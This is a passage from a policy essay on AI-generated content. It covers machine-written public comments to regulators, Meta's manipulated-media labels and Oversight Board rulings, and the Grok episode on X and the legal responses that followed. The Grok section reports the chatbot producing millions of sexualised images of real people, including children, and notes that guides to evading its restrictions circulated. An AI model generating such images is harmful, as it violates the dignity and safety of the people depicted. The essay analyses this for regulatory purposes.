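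The attorney general pursued the firms that had used real people's names. Three agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and three more settled for $615,000 in 2023. Impersonation was a suitable label for this conduct because investigators could ask the people named whether they had agreed, and the answer didn't depend on anyone's view of net neutrality. The office did not accuse the broadband companies of breaking the law, because it had no evidence that they knew about the false names. The student's invented names also misled the FCC, but the student hadn't stolen anyone's identity.

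None of this required generative AI, and the methods were crude, which helped investigators. In 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao identified 1.3 million comments as versions of a single letter in which software had swapped phrases for synonyms. A language model can write each comment from scratch. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, sent 1,001 machine-written comments to a federal website about a change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments received. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them. People he asked to sort human comments from machine-written ones did no better than guessing.

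### When the names are real

In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles region voted 7–5 against rules meant to phase out gas water heaters and furnaces. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing them. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. The platform can help a campaign produce individual letters instead of identical ones. It is unclear how much of this campaign's text AI wrote.

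The regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors, and at least three said they hadn't written the messages and knew nothing about them. The old category applies to those three cases as it did in New York. These denials are a good reason to check many more messages, but they can't show what share of the 20,000 were false.

But if staff had reached all 20,000 people and every one had confirmed agreeing to the message, neither impersonation nor fraud would apply. No one's name would have been misused, and each message would truthfully state its signer's opinion. A cap on comments per person would change nothing either, because each person would have sent only one.

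Staff can read a form letter once and record that 20,000 copies arrived. If a model has worded each letter differently, somebody has to read them all to find out whether they contain new arguments. At two minutes each, that takes about 670 hours, or nearly 17 weeks for one full-time employee. Child-safety staff have the same problem with generated images, because software can't group them the way it groups copies.

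Varied letters can also mislead officials about how strongly people feel. A board member who receives a personal letter assumes that somebody cared enough to write it, but if software wrote it, the letter is evidence only that someone was willing to click a button. The board member may draw a false conclusion even though the signer hasn't lied.

### The case for mass participation

There is a strong case against treating mass-produced public comments as abuse. Americans have a constitutional right to petition the government, and organised campaigns have long given people wording to send, from printed postcards to online forms. Someone who signs a letter that another person drafted still holds the opinion in it. Companies have long paid lawyers to write their comments, and nobody calls those comments fake. An AI tool gives similar help, at almost no cost, to a tenant who writes poorly or speaks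 little English. It is hard to see why the tenant's comment would be an improper burden on agencies if the company's is not.

Federal procedure also helps officials handle large numbers of comments. An agency has to address the arguments in comments on a federal rule rather than count them as votes, and repeating an argument 10,000 times doesn't make it stronger. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, treated mass comments, computer-generated comments and falsely attributed comments as separate matters. It advised that agencies could publish one example of an identical comment instead of every copy. Software that sorts comments by argument would extend this approach to letters with different wording. It might miss an unusual letter that describes a problem nobody else had noticed, so staff would still need to read any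 comments the software couldn't group.

This reply is weaker for a local board. Its members may be elected officials, who have good reason to care how many residents support a measure, and their impression of public opinion can decide a 7–5 vote. It matters more to them that 20,000 residents exist and agree than who wrote the letters. The board could check much of this by emailing each commenter a link to confirm the message. This would have caught the messages whose supposed authors knew nothing about them and required one click from everyone else, although a determined cheat could set up email accounts to click the links.

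Asking campaigns to say who organised them and whether software wrote the letters would help with the rest. Board members could then treat a varied batch of letters like a petition, as evidence of how many people agree rather than how much effort each person made. Residents would lose nothing, because the board would still count every one of them.

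## Meta's rules on manipulated video and coordinated accounts

Google stopped relying on whether software had written a page. Meta, then called Facebook, began with a rule that depended on how someone had made a video, and only later moved away from it. Its rule against networks of accounts that hide who runs them applies however the posts were made, even if every post is true.

### A rule for deepfakes

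In January 2020, Facebook announced a manipulated-media rule that set two conditions for removing a video, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020). The video had to mislead viewers into thinking that someone in it had said words they never said, through editing that an average person wouldn't notice. It also had to be made with AI or machine learning that merged, replaced or superimposed content to make it look authentic. Parody and satire were exempt.

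A narrow rule suits a company that hosts political argument because it leaves ordinary editing alone. But it didn't cover a well-known video from the year before, which had been edited to make Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem to slur her speech. BNN Bloomberg (2020) noted that the video wasn't technically a deepfake, and that Facebook had since admitted moving too slowly to limit its spread.

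### The looped Biden video

When Joe Biden went to vote in October 2022, he and his adult granddaughter exchanged "I Voted" stickers. He placed hers above her chest, where she had shown him, and kissed her on the cheek. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip that repeated the moment of contact so that Biden seemed to be groping her. The caption called him a paedophile. Another user reported the clip as hate speech, and Meta closed the report without review. On appeal, a human reviewer left the clip up.

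The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations do not. In February 2024 the Board agreed that the clip broke no rule, because it wasn't made with AI and it showed Biden doing something he hadn't done, rather than saying something he hadn't said. The loop was also too obvious to fool an average viewer.

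The Board nevertheless called the rule "incoherent". It objected that Meta focused on how people made content rather than on the harm it wanted to prevent, such as election interference. Experts told the Board that videos altered without AI are common and can be just as misleading. The Board advised Meta to extend the rule to audio and to content showing people doing things they didn't do, however it was made, and to say which harms the rule was meant to prevent. It also advised Meta to label altered media instead of removing it, unless the media broke another rule.

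The 2020 rule could cover minor deceptions and miss serious ones. A realistic AI video of a mayor announcing the wrong opening hours for the swimming pool would have met both conditions for removal. A fake audio recording of the same mayor confessing to ballot fraud would have met neither, because it wasn't a video. Dickinson's warning about rules that target techniques applies here.

### Labels, and the photographers who got them

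Meta began labelling content "Made with AI" in May 2024. Photographers soon complained that real pictures with small Photoshop adjustments got the same label as wholly generated images. In July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info" but kept applying it to the same set of images, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). Meta acknowledges in the Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* that the labelling of minor edits surprised many creators.

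The label was literally true because the photographer's software had used AI, but viewers could take it to mean that the scene never happened.

Meta now has three labels, which the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* describes.

| Label | Trigger | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Signs of AI in a still image's metadata (data stored in the file), or the user's own disclosure | Software |
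| High Risk | Reliable signs of digital alteration by any method, and a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter | Meta's in-house policy staff |
| High Risk AI | The same, plus reliable signs that AI was used | Meta's in-house policy staff |

The AI Info label still depends on how a post was made, while the other two depend mainly on the risk of deception, as the Board wanted. None of the labels automatically reduces how many people see a post, but users who try to reshare a post with a High Risk label may see a warning.

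Meta's software can apply the AI Info label only to still images, because it relies on metadata that many image generators embed. It can label images whose posters leave the metadata in place, but someone can easily strip the metadata from a fake photograph, and Meta doesn't require users to disclose AI use in images. For video and audio, Meta depends on users to disclose AI use and requires them to do so when the content is realistic. However, Meta told the Board that it penalizes users only for repeated failures to disclose, and only in cases that reach its specialist staff.

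### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of shattered buildings. Its text read "Live now" and claimed to show the Israeli city of Haifa. The page had 161,000 followers, and the post drew more than 700,000 views.

Six users reported the post nine times, but Meta's software never sent it to a human reviewer. A separate program queued it for outside fact-checkers the day it appeared, but they never reviewed it, even though the news agency Agence France-Presse had debunked a very similar video. After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta said that the post needed no label and that too much time had passed for a label to matter.

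In March 2026 the Oversight Board ruled that the video should have had a High Risk AI label. It did not order removal, because the video was unlikely to lead to imminent violence. By then the video was already offline. The Board had asked who ran the page, and Meta had investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts, which took down the page and the video. One administrator had misrepresented their identity, another already had a disabled account, and the third had broken the spam policy by artificially boosting engagement. Because the removal rested on these account violations, nobody had to prove that the video was fake.

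Meta could have made the same enquiries in June 2025, and the Board criticised it for waiting until it was asked. The page was also eligible to earn money through a Meta programme, so its administrators had a reason to seek views during a war.

The Board made seven recommendations, and Meta answered them on 8 May 2026. According to its *Oversight Board recommendations*, Meta would partly implement three, on detection tools, watermarks and visible records of a file's origin. It was still assessing whether it could apply High Risk labels far more often and publish its penalties for failing to disclose AI. It said it already did what the Board wanted on misinformation during crises. It rejected a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Board co-chair Khaled Mansour called that rejection "a missed opportunity for structural clarity"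 and added that a few earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years.

The Board objected to an AI-specific rule in 2024 and asked for one in 2026, but the two rules have different purposes. Meta used the first to decide what to delete, and how a video was made was a poor guide to harm. The second would mostly tell people when they must disclose AI and how Meta records where a file came from. Because its purpose is to tell viewers how content was made, it makes sense to base it on the use of AI.

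### A councillor's fake opinions

The Haifa ruling was one of several in which the Board criticized Meta's labels. In June 2025 it considered manipulated audio of a supposed phone call about rigging an election in Iraqi Kurdistan. The Board called Meta's handling of manipulated media "incoherent and unjustifiable", as reported in Tech Edition's *Meta slammed by Oversight Board for 'incoherent' handling of AI-manipulated content*, and asked for the same label on every copy. That November it ruled on protest footage with false chants supporting Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president. About 100,000 people had seen the footage, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*, and no one had checked it because the fact-checking queue held too many other posts.

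A more revealing case concerned a Labour councillor in Scotland. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic video that made her appear to welcome refugees even if they committed rape. She reported it and appealed, and no human at Meta reviewed it. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* of September 2026 considered three of Meta's policies:

- **Hateful conduct.** A majority ordered removal because the video accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes.
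- **Misinformation.** This policy, which contains the manipulated-media rules, would have justified only a High Risk AI label, in the majority's view.
- **Bullying and harassment.** The video did not break this policy, because an elected official gets less protection than a private person.

The old category of hate speech therefore gave grounds for removing the video, which the AI rules did not. But it protected refugees, not the woman whose face the video used. If the video had shown the fake councillor confessing to fiddling her expenses, it would probably have stayed up with a label at most. One minority of the Board thought the video was political speech about her views and not an attack on refugees. Another minority would have removed it as misinformation, partly because Meta seldom applies its AI labels.

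Meta had justified the missing label by pointing to the video's low engagement and "satirical" nature, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician*. The album and video together had about 5,000 views. Low engagement may be a fair reason to give one video low priority, but it is a poor basis for handling the combined harm of many such videos. If people made similar videos of 1,000 councillors and each drew 5,000 views, the total would be five million, yet every video could fall below the threshold.

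On the same day, the Board ordered Meta to remove an AI video mocking a young Muslim campaigner. It described Meta's deepfake rules as "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The Board made nine recommendations across the two cases, and Meta had 60 days to respond.

In December 2026 the Oversight Board considered a possible scam, described in its *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content* (2026). A page calling itself an "AI narrator" had posted a video of a Buddhist monk on a real peace march, asking for support and linking to paid subscriptions. A majority allowed the video under the fraud rules because the page disclosed that it was fictional and made no urgent appeal for donations. But it said the video should have had an AI Info label, and it asked Meta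 to stop treating urgency as a requirement for charity fraud. The minority thought the video was meant to deceive, since viewers had to click through to other pages to find the disclaimers. A label on the video itself would have met much of that objection, which is the strongest argument for labels that depend on technique.

### Networks that hide who runs them

Meta's other category is "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Gleicher (2019) reports in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that Meta removed more than 50 such networks in a year. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* defines the broader offence as deception by a network of accounts, pages or groups under common control, for example about the identity or origin of the people they claim to represent. The offence becomes "coordinated inauthentic behavior" when it is particularly sophisticated, centres on false identities,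 and uses "adversarial methods" to avoid detection or seem authentic.

Meta's rules on coordinated accounts apply whatever the posts say. Gleicher (2020), then Meta's head of security policy, explained in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* that some of the content deceptive networks share breaks no rule by itself, so Meta acts on the behaviour. One example was people who used US political issues merely to draw visitors to pages full of advertisements. The policy therefore prohibits a network of invented people from posting even a true story, but does not cover a false story posted by its real author.

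Two episodes from the war between Israel and Iran show the difference. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported on a network of fake X profiles, allegedly linked to Israel, that used AI and urged Iranians to resist their government. Israel's foreign minister openly shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack happened, but forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated. X has its own rules, but if both episodes had taken place on Facebook, Meta's category for coordinated accounts would cover the network, even if every message were a sincere opinion. It would not cover the minister, because his identity was never in doubt.

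### Posting at volume under one's own name

AI-generated videos and images were everywhere on Facebook during Hungary's 2026 election campaign, according to the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN (2026)). Politicians posted some of them, as did influencers linked to Megafon, an organisation that promotes the Fidesz party and had revenue of about $19 million in 2025. One of these influencers posted a realistic AI video of Péter Magyar, a rival politician, raging about a leak of party supporters' data. The influencer's loyalties were public, so Meta had no false identity to find. Hungarian fact-checkers found most of the AI content they saw easy to recognise, and they thought debunking it would waste their time.

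Suppose an activist posts 500 AI-written messages a day on a page under their own name. The activist hasn't misled anyone about who is speaking, while someone who posts ten messages a day through ten invented people has broken the rules. That difference makes sense if the harm is a false impression that many people agree, but it makes less sense if the harm is one person's posts filling the feed so that readers can't find anything else.

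Meta's *inauthentic sharing* policy is close to a volume rule. It reduces the reach of people who push the same content at high rates through many seemingly separate pages or accounts. This rule doesn't cover the activist with one page either. A network could also try to avoid it by having a language model reword each post, since the rule refers to "the same content". Meta's spam policy covers some "overwhelming" practices, but only when people use them to inflate engagement artificially.

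Robertson reports in *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms* that in 2021 Facebook extended its approach to troll farms to cover groups that use real accounts to break its rules together. A group no longer has to use false identities to be covered, but it still has to be breaking some other rule.

### What reviewers need to know

To apply the 2020 rule, a reviewer had to work out how someone had made a video, what the speaker had actually said and whether the video would fool viewers. As generators improve, it gets harder to tell from a video alone how it was made. Metadata helps only if the maker's software adds it and nobody strips it out. Meta sits on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which sets a standard for recording a file's origin. Yet the Oversight Board cited a study in which only some of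 the images and videos from Meta's own AI tools were properly labeled.

A case against a network depends on who controls the accounts, which more realistic video doesn't conceal. Meta can also remove many accounts and all their posts after one investigation, so the work doesn't grow with each new post. But AI lets operators vary the wording of each account's posts, as campaigns can with public comments, which removes a common clue that the accounts belong together. Finding a network also takes specialists and internal records, so outsiders usually can't check Meta's conclusion, and users who report a single post may not know that a network exists.

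The network category is also vague, because Meta's policy doesn't define "particularly sophisticated" operations. An earlier version required operators to be mainly seeking to manipulate public debate, and also banned misleading people about a page's ownership, its purpose or the popularity of its posts. The current version omits this wording, which matters for cases like Megafon. Its influencers were open about which party they supported, but the exact source of its money is unknown. It is unclear whether hiding a funder counts as deception about "the entity that they represent". The older ban on hiding a purpose or controlling network might have given a clearer answer.

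Gleicher acknowledged "gray areas" between acceptable and deceptive behaviour. As with Google's ban on scaled content, exact thresholds would be easy to evade. But the Board, following human rights law, says rules on speech should be clear enough for people to adjust their conduct and should limit enforcers' discretion. Meta's label rules did not meet that standard, and the network category would have trouble meeting it.

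### What the published figures count

Over 29 days in October 2024, AI Info labels appeared on more than 360 million items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*. The labels appeared on screens about 1.4 trillion times, and users clicked on or otherwise interacted with them around 86 million times, or about once per 16,000 appearances. These figures don't prove that the labels work or fail, since people can read a label without clicking it, and Meta records a view whenever a label appears, whether or not anyone notices it.

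The figures also leave out AI content that Meta didn't label, so nobody can work out what share Meta caught. They don't separate fake news footage from retouched holiday photos, and they exclude High Risk labels, which are meant for serious deception. The Board has asked Meta to report how many High Risk labels it applied in each quarter of 2026, and said that lacking a total for comparison was no excuse for withholding the number.

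Counts of removed networks have a similar limitation, because they include only the networks that Meta found. An increase in removals could mean more deception or better detection. Fact-checkers' figures are also ambiguous. According to EFCSN, a record 20% of fact-checking articles in Europe dealt with AI-related content in December 2025, but that share reflects what fact-checkers chose to examine as well as what people posted.

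## Sexualised images made with Grok: takedown and duties on the generator

Meta's rules cover pictures and videos that users upload, but from 29 December 2025, X (formerly Twitter) supplied the pictures itself. At a user's request, its built-in chatbot, Grok, would alter a photograph that someone else had posted and publish the result on X. People used it to undress strangers, celebrities and children in photographs.

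### Eleven days

Requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January 2026, according to an analysis by Peryton Intelligence reported in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). To estimate the output, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It classed 101 as sexualised images of children. Scaled up, that gives about three million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is less certain because, with only 101 cases, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

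The New York Times (2026) separately estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. It ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether they were sexual, and staff checked a selection by hand. The CCDH figure works out at about 273,000 a day, but it includes men and children, so the two counts agree fairly well.

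Neither figure is a count of victims. The CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had agreed, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, and some adults may have altered their own pictures. Still, the figures are unusually good for this kind of abuse, since Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on AI-made intimate imagery is as scarce as data on AI fraud. Researchers could sample Grok's output only because Grok posted it in public.

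X first limited image creation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports. Payment makes a user easier to trace but adds little to the cost of each image, since someone who pays $8 a month and makes 1,000 images pays less than a cent for each. On 14 January X also blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and blocked some images in places where the law forbids them. The standalone Grok app reportedly went on undressing people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

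Five months later, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an elected American politician on Grok's own website, and guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly (summarised in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*, 2026). Dozens is far fewer than 200,000 a day, but *Wired* was looking for examples, not counting them.

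### A category built around one image

Most of these pictures fall, or nearly fall, under non-consensual intimate imagery, a category that lawmakers and platforms developed for "revenge porn", typically a private photograph posted by a former partner. Enforcement deals with individual images, depends on a lack of consent, and places duties on the person who posted the image and the site that hosts it. The usual remedy is to remove the image when the person shown asks.

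The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including a realistic one made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, four months after the Grok episode, it has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

Playboy, a covered platform, lists the four parts of a valid request in *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*: a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement that the person shown did not consent to publication, and contact details. The victim doesn't have to prove who made the image or how, so someone who can't tell whether a picture is a leaked photograph or a fake can use the same form for either. This is an advantage over any rule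 that depends on how the image was made.

The FTC enforces the removal duty. In May 2026 it wrote to a dozen websites urging them to comply, and it runs a site where victims can report a platform that misses the 48-hour deadline. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains what to do in that case. None of these steps is a penalty, and the duty was only four months old when the FTC published that advice.

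The Act would also not have covered much of what Grok made, because its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct. Briefly describes the trend as putting people in underwear or bikinis and in provocative poses. A woman whose colleague posts such a picture of her has no right to removal under the Act, although the CCDH would count the image as sexualised. UK law also covers images of people in their underwear.

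### Seconds to make, hours to remove

Removal works well for a single leaked photograph, because a site can match copies to the original and each removal makes the picture harder to find. It works less well against a generator, which can keep producing new images of the victim.

An abuser who needs 20 seconds for each image can make 30 of one woman in ten minutes. Once she learns that they exist, she has to find each post, copy its address and add it to a request. If that takes five minutes per image, reporting all 30 will take her two and a half hours. The duty to remove copies of a reported image doesn't help her much, because the 30 images differ. The next evening the abuser can make 30 more from the same photograph.

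The 48 hours a platform has to answer a removal request also benefit the abuser. The person who posts such a picture usually wants attention or humiliation, not money, and gets most of it in the first hours, so removal on the second day hardly lowers v, the value of a success. At the CCDH's average rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have produced about 547,000 more in those 48 hours.

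The work also grows for the platform. If one in a hundred of the three million images had led to a takedown request, X would have received 30,000 requests in 11 days. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 57 people working eight-hour days. If the company instead changes what the generator will produce, that one change applies to every later prompt.

Removal would still be necessary, because a filter that stopped 98% of the requests on 2 January would have let almost 4,000 through that day. A removal rule could also do more than it does now if a complaint covered the person instead of the picture. After one valid request, X could refuse further edits of that person's photographs, or of any photograph from her account, for as long as she wished. The Take It Down Act doesn't require this, because a website that only hosts pictures has no edits to refuse.

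### Who could reach the generator

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023 a week later. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. Because these duties go further than removal on request, Ofcom can ask why X connected an image generator to a social network without adequate precautions.

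However, Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act mainly covers services where users see one another's content, search services and publishers of pornography. It generally does not cover an image that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic or the service lets users share it with each other. If the image is pornographic, the service must check viewers' ages. Ofcom could therefore investigate Grok's replies on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app, even if the model and the victim were the same.

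Two other UK authorities could act on the generation of images, which Ofcom's powers leave out. On 6 February it became a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody shared it. Police can use this law against users, but prosecuting even 1% of one day's requests at the January peak would have meant almost 2,000 suspects, not all of them in the UK. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation into X and xAI, Grok's developer. It is examining whether they processed personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images. Data protection is an older category than the Online Safety Act and has nothing to do with sexual images. It covers generation because it applies to the use of someone's photograph, whether or not the result is posted.

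The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reviews the three annual risk reports X has produced and finds that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the network. In one report, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as low risk.

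French prosecutors moved first, adding the Grok images to an existing investigation of X by 2 January after two members of parliament wrote to them, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. The offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine. Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, was summoned for questioning on 20 April but did not attend. In May investigating judges took over the case, and the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and the companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that in August the head of the Paris cybercrime section was still pressing for that step, in a book about her work.

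On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed separate lawsuits against X Corp. and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. According to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a summary of a *Wired* article, the states allege that the companies ignored industry safety standards and deliberately chose weak safeguards to draw users to a lagging product. The states are suing over the design of the generator, so their cases do not depend on any single image.

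The table shows where each of these stood in early December 2026.

| Authority | What it can act on | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | X's handling of illegal content on X | Open since 12 January; no provisional finding announced by mid-October |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Use of personal data by X and xAI | Opened 3 February |
| European Commission, under the Digital Services Act | X's assessment and reduction of risks | Open since 26 January |
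| Paris prosecutors and judges | Crimes by the companies and their managers | Judicial investigation since May |
| Virginia and Oregon | Design of Grok and conduct of its owners | Lawsuits filed 23 November |

None of them had announced a penalty over the images. The EU's €120 million fine against X in late 2025 was for misleading blue checkmarks, and the US Justice Department has since backed X's challenge to it (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Ofcom could impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. SpaceX put the legal risk connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing papers, according to Clubic.

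Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some pornography on X had remained accessible to accounts that had not proved their age. X fixed this at once, and in October Ofcom set aside the child-access part of its investigation to concentrate on illegal content. The fault was not directly related to Grok, but the fix is the clearest example so far of a regulator's evidence changing the design of X.

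### Content and capability

Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* offers an explanation of why regulators reacted so quickly and why their tools fitted so badly. The year's events support one half of its argument better than the other.

Regulators could act quickly because the harm was familiar and only the way the images were made was new. They did not have to persuade anyone that child abuse material is harmful or that intimate images require consent, so they could extend existing prohibitions without defining AI or holding long consultations. Authorities in Australia, Brazil, Canada, India and Japan also pressed X under rules they already had.

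Authorities opened cases quickly. French prosecutors acted within five days of the feature's launch, and Ofcom within two weeks. But eleven months later, the regulators had not reached a decision on conduct that almost nobody defends. Agreement that the conduct was wrong did not settle what X had to foresee, which safeguards would have been proportionate, or which company was responsible for which version of Grok. X had made its main changes by 14 January, before any authority had ruled, so publicity and the threat of action may have achieved more than the legal powers did.

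Platform law mostly assumes that a company supplies capabilities, such as hosting, search and recommendations, while users supply the content. The company's duty is therefore to deal with bad content after it appears. But Grok generated the images itself. Removal, labels and account bans come only after an image exists, so the work grows with the number of images while the generator keeps running. Just Security concludes that regulators should govern what the model can do.

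Ofcom's account of its own powers is strong evidence for this. The European evidence is weaker. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a closely related system, so X should have covered it in its risk reports under existing law. On that view, the split between content and capability did not stop the Commission from acting. X left Grok out of the reports, and nobody made X include it. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions would be better than vigorous enforcement of the existing ones. This is compatible with Ofcom's account, because Vergnolle is writing about a generator inside a very large platform, while the UK gap concerns a generator outside one. Even a regulator that won every argument about X would have no power under platform law over a small website that only makes images.

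Just Security is also persuasive about location. X blocked certain requests from users in countries where the images are illegal, but someone in another country can make a fake of a woman in Leeds, and her neighbours can see it within minutes. A block based on where the woman lives would address the harm more directly, but a generator can't tell that from her photograph, so only a worldwide limit would work.

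### Three objections

A duty on the generator is hardest to justify for general-purpose tools, because any capable image editor can alter a photograph of a person, and so can a skilled user of ordinary software. Just Security argues that having legitimate uses is a poor defence when the harmful use is foreseeable and severe, and proportionate controls could reduce it. Grok on X met all three conditions. A downloadable model may not meet the last one, because users can remove its safeguards. The digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that developers should not be liable when someone else defeats their precautions, provided the precautions were reasonable and the system does not explicitly facilitate such images. That seems fair, since the FTC's dispute over Rytr's review writer depended on a similar point about honest uses.

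Rules of this kind also affect lawful images. A swimwear model may want to edit her own pictures, and nothing in a photograph shows whether the person in it agreed. Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026) thinks such apps deserve to be shunned but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". The effect on lawful users depends on what the tool must refuse. If a general chatbot declines to sexualise photographs of real people, the swimwear model is inconvenienced but can use other software. If a state bans the underlying ability to edit bodies or clothing, the ban also affects clothes shops, film studios and medical illustrators.

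The risk that lawful images will be removed comes mainly from the Take It Down Act. A platform that ignores a valid request risks an FTC penalty, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. Since it has only 48 hours to decide, its safest choice is to delete. The request must be signed but needs no proof of the sender's identity or the lack of consent, so someone could use it against a news photograph or an adult performer's own work. A duty on the generator largely avoids this danger, because refusing to make an image doesn't remove anything already published. It can still block satire, but satirists can usually make their point without a realistic nude.

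Lawmakers who worry that a removal rule puts existing speech at risk therefore have some reason to prefer a limit on generation. That limit is easier to defend when it applies to companies that run the tool themselves.

### The EU's ban

The EU has added such a limit to its AI Act. The Council adopted it on 29 June 2026 and it has applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* (2026). It covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child abuse material. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes three prohibited acts: selling a system made to produce such material, using a system to produce it and, the one that matters for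 Grok, selling a system without reasonable safety measures against producing it.

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records that in March Parliament had proposed exempting systems with "effective" safety measures. "Reasonable" is an easier standard for developers to meet, because a measure that users regularly defeat is hardly effective but might be reasonable if the company chose it carefully and kept improving it. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among the expected safeguards. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, will need to settle whether "intimate parts" includes a body in a bikini. If it doesn't, the most common type of image from the Grok episode will fall outside the ban. X's own January restriction, which mentions revealing clothing, is broader.

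EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the new bans through a bill meant to simplify the Act when a proper procedure for adding prohibitions already existed. They could do this because the norm behind the bans is settled and few politicians want to vote against them. The rush also left less time to argue about the wording.

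Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used the older Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep such apps from spreading. That makes sense, because app stores and search engines are easier to find than anonymous developers.

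Early evidence shows why it may be needed. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, checked the ten most-visited nudifier sites on the morning the ban began and could still open nine in Germany and Italy. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard seemed to be a box where users confirm they have consent. Mantzarlis uploaded a realistic image of a person who did not exist, to avoid harming anyone. No site rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

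The test has a limit. The ban protects real people, so the sites broke no rule by altering pictures of an invented woman, though they had no apparent way of knowing she was invented. Mantzarlis suggests letting investigators test with real photographs donated by volunteers. At least two sites sent the pictures to a model they labelled as Qwen, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In those cases the site is clearly the better target for enforcement, because it chose the purpose and runs the service.

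An expert interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* argued that the person who makes or shares a sexualised image should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove they never gave it. A tick-box where users claim to have consent only appears to shift this burden, because the site keeps no evidence that the person shown agreed.

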